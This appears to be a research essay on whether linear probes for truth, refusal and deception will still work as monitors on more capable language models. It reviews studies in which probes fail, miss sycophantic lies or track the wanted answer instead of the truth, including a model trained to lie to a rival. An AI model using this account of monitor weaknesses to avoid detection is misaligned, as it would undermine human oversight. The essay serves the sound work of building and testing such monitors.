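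Christiano and colleagues reject any training strategy for which they can construct a plausible failure, whatever its probability, and they don't claim that this worst case is likely. *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem has no solution unless the predictor's concepts overlap with people's, so that the diamond is a natural concept for both.

A language model's concepts seem likely to overlap somewhat with human ones, because the model needs human concepts to predict human text. It also needs to represent what people believe, which makes the human simulator a more realistic worry.

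### The inference from past models

The case for expecting these directions in a much more capable model can be set out as an argument:

1. When researchers have repeated the extraction on a new chat model, they have usually found a direction for refusal, truth or a character trait.
2. A much more capable model will resemble those models in whatever respects made the search succeed.
3. So repeating the extraction will probably work on the more capable model too.

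For monitoring, the new direction must also represent the same property as before and relate to behaviour in the same way, and the developers must be able to check both.

The evidence for the first premise is good. It covers refusal in 13 chat models, the Assistant Axis in three and deception in 31. Prompted lies tended to be easier to detect in the more capable models.

There is also reason to expect the pattern to continue, because representing useful distinctions, including the one between true and false statements, helps a model predict text. This happened in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers. But a more capable model need not represent truth as a single direction.

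### Similar models and similar data

The second premise is the weaker one. The 13 chat models share an architecture and learned from overlapping text, so they are not 13 independent tests. Even if they were, a method that fails on 21% of models would succeed on all 13 about one time in 20. Studies that find limits to these directions also test a narrow range of models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, uses four Llama and Gemma models with at most 9 billion parameters.

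A large jump in capability might come from a new architecture, from training that relies much less on human text, or from knowledge that a system accumulates while it runs. Existing experiments provide little evidence about whether the directions would survive any of these changes.

However, the similarity of past models is a problem only if the next one differs from them. If it is another transformer trained on much the same text, which its developers will know in advance, past models are a reasonable guide. Developers can also extract the directions again at checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model. That would catch gradual changes better than sudden ones, and it would miss changes that happen after training.

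### Searches that failed

Researchers who look for a direction and don't find one may never publish the result, which would make the published record too favourable. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with these directions.

Researchers do publish some failures. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one dataset, such as biology questions or maths word problems, often failed on other datasets. This makes it less likely that researchers are hiding most of their negative results.

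A probe can fail on a new task even when the model has a direction for that task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some probes for Llama-3.3-70B failed badly on other kinds of truth or lying, yet every kind had a probe that scored above 0.95 on its own data. Reports of finding no direction at all in a capable model are rare. Such failures may seldom happen, or researchers may seldom publish them, and developers of closed models, who have the most relevant results, can keep them private. Registering searches publicly before running them would help to settle which explanation is right.

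### A direction that stays while its effect changes

A direction can survive in a model's activations after it stops predicting what the model does. For example, preference training has left vectors for toxic text in place while the model learned to bypass them. Some reasoning models also show a strong refusal signal until just before they comply.

Post-training can also change which behaviours a direction covers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies. Probes generalised between sycophancy and the five types much better in base models than in chat models, so post-training seems to make models represent sycophancy more separately. A developer who tested a truth monitor only on the base model could therefore wrongly expect it to catch sycophantic lies in the chat model. Such changes may also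 happen quickly. Truth directions can shift within one conversation, and researchers dispute whether misalignment training produces abrupt changes.

Training that rewards a model for satisfying a probe can also change what the probe measures.

Researchers can check whether a direction has survived by repeating the steering and ablation tests on every new model. This works well for refusal, which is easy to recognize, but less well for deception, because researchers have to know which replies are deceptive before they can tell whether the direction still predicts them.

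### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

The most serious objection is that people can't label answers to questions beyond their knowledge. Developers can train a truth probe on statements about capital cities, but they would want to use it on, say, a model's claim that complicated new software has no hidden flaw.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, as in 37 + 15 = 62.

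Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe had to cope with harder questions and with a model that was giving wrong answers, both at once. They measured how much of the gap it closed between a floor, a probe trained on Bob's own answers, and a ceiling, a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts:

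share of gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap:

| Probe | Training data | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on answer pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
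| Contrast-Consistent Search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | all questions | 15% |

The probe on answer pairs reads the model's activations twice, once with each possible answer added to the question. Contrast-Consistent Search, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), uses the same pairs but needs almost no labels. It searches for a direction along which the two answers get confident and opposite scores. In principle this avoids the labelling problem, because the method can learn from questions that nobody can answer, but including the hard questions made it much worse. It also can't separate truth from human opinion, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

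The results for labelled probes are encouraging, and the share recovered rose with the capability of the base model. But the "hard" questions were hard only relative to the others, with larger numbers or less populous cities, and the researchers knew all the answers. Bob's errors followed simple rules. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, and probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead of the truth.

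Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives an extreme example of that last problem. He used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to answer truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In the ally's prompts, the true answer and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained there can learn either. On the rival's prompts, where the two are always opposite, the probe scored an AUC of 0.006 for truth, which means it detected the answer the task called for almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the truth was still linearly readable. The comparison doesn't isolate why the second probe did better, because its training set was also larger and included labelled lies. His figures come from the model's final layer, which fits Mallen and colleagues' warning about later layers.

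### Harder tests since 2023

Later studies have used questions that are hard in other ways. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* starts with simple facts about which country a city is in, then combines them into statements that require counting, such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes trained on the simple facts generalised poorly to the counting statements, and probes trained on the counting statements only began to work in later layers. By contrast, Bao and colleagues had found that probes trained on simple statements generalised to exam and trivia questions, many of which the model can answer by recalling facts. Extra steps of reasoning may therefore affect generalisation more than the obscurity of a fact does.

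In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested prompts and probes on data in which truth isn't the most prominent feature. These methods learned from easy labelled questions, from unlabelled ones, or from both. The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

- When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually cost less than 5 points.
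- When they asked whether political claims were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning instead.
- When they mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no objectively right answer, the methods were about as confident on the values as on the maths.

In one more encouraging result, a probe trained only to identify the larger of two numbers also distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones, with an AUC of 0.87 in the 70B model and 0.67 in the 8B model. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that more capable models help, but it compares only two models. Combining several probes, or combining labelled with unlabelled training, helped in some tests but not others.

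Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in real use. They caught the failures only because they had the right answers, which a developer using a probe on questions beyond human knowledge won't have.

As a partial remedy, Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person plan ways to fool other people and then label what really happened. This would give a probe examples in which truth and appearance differ, but only for tricks that a person can devise. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. People can then look more closely at the cases where the probe disagrees with them or with the model.

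### Three outcomes of a jump

The mildest outcome is that the old vector fails but the same procedure finds a new one that works. When Duan's updates to small models damaged a probe, retraining the probe usually repaired it. The monitor would not work until someone retrained it. A developer who keeps a set of labelled prompts could spot the failure quickly, but the model would be unmonitored if its capabilities jumped between tests. A developer who saw a score like Jayabahu's 0.006 might also conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, when the probe only needed better training data.

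It would be more dangerous if the procedure found a direction with a different meaning, because the monitor could still pass its tests. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows how this can happen within one model. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1 8B, the polarity-sensitive direction, which reverses for negated statements, explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, while the general truth direction explained only about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in the middle layers. If the general direction emerged at a later relative depth in a more capable model, a team that repeated the same procedure at the old relative depth could find the polarity-sensitive direction instead, and tests that used only affirmative facts would not reveal the mistake.

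To guard against this, developers can test a new direction on cases where its possible meanings would give different results, such as negated statements, sycophantic lies and popular misconceptions. These tests can rule out only the meanings that someone has thought of. They also can't separate truth from human belief on questions that people get wrong without knowing it, so a monitor could mark a false answer as true when its users most need a warning.

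The third possibility is that there is no linear direction to find. Suppose a toy model has two activations. The first is 1 if a statement says the diamond is in the vault and −1 if it says the diamond is gone. The second is 1 if the diamond is really there and −1 if it isn't. True statements have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and no linear probe can separate them. The activations still contain the information, because their product is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

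A developer in this position would at least know that the monitor didn't work. Before giving up on monitoring the property, they should try other layers, other tokens and better examples, then a non-linear probe. If those fail too, the model may not have the concept in any form that people can recognise. The developer would then have to rely on evidence from outside the activations, such as the model's behaviour and written reasoning.
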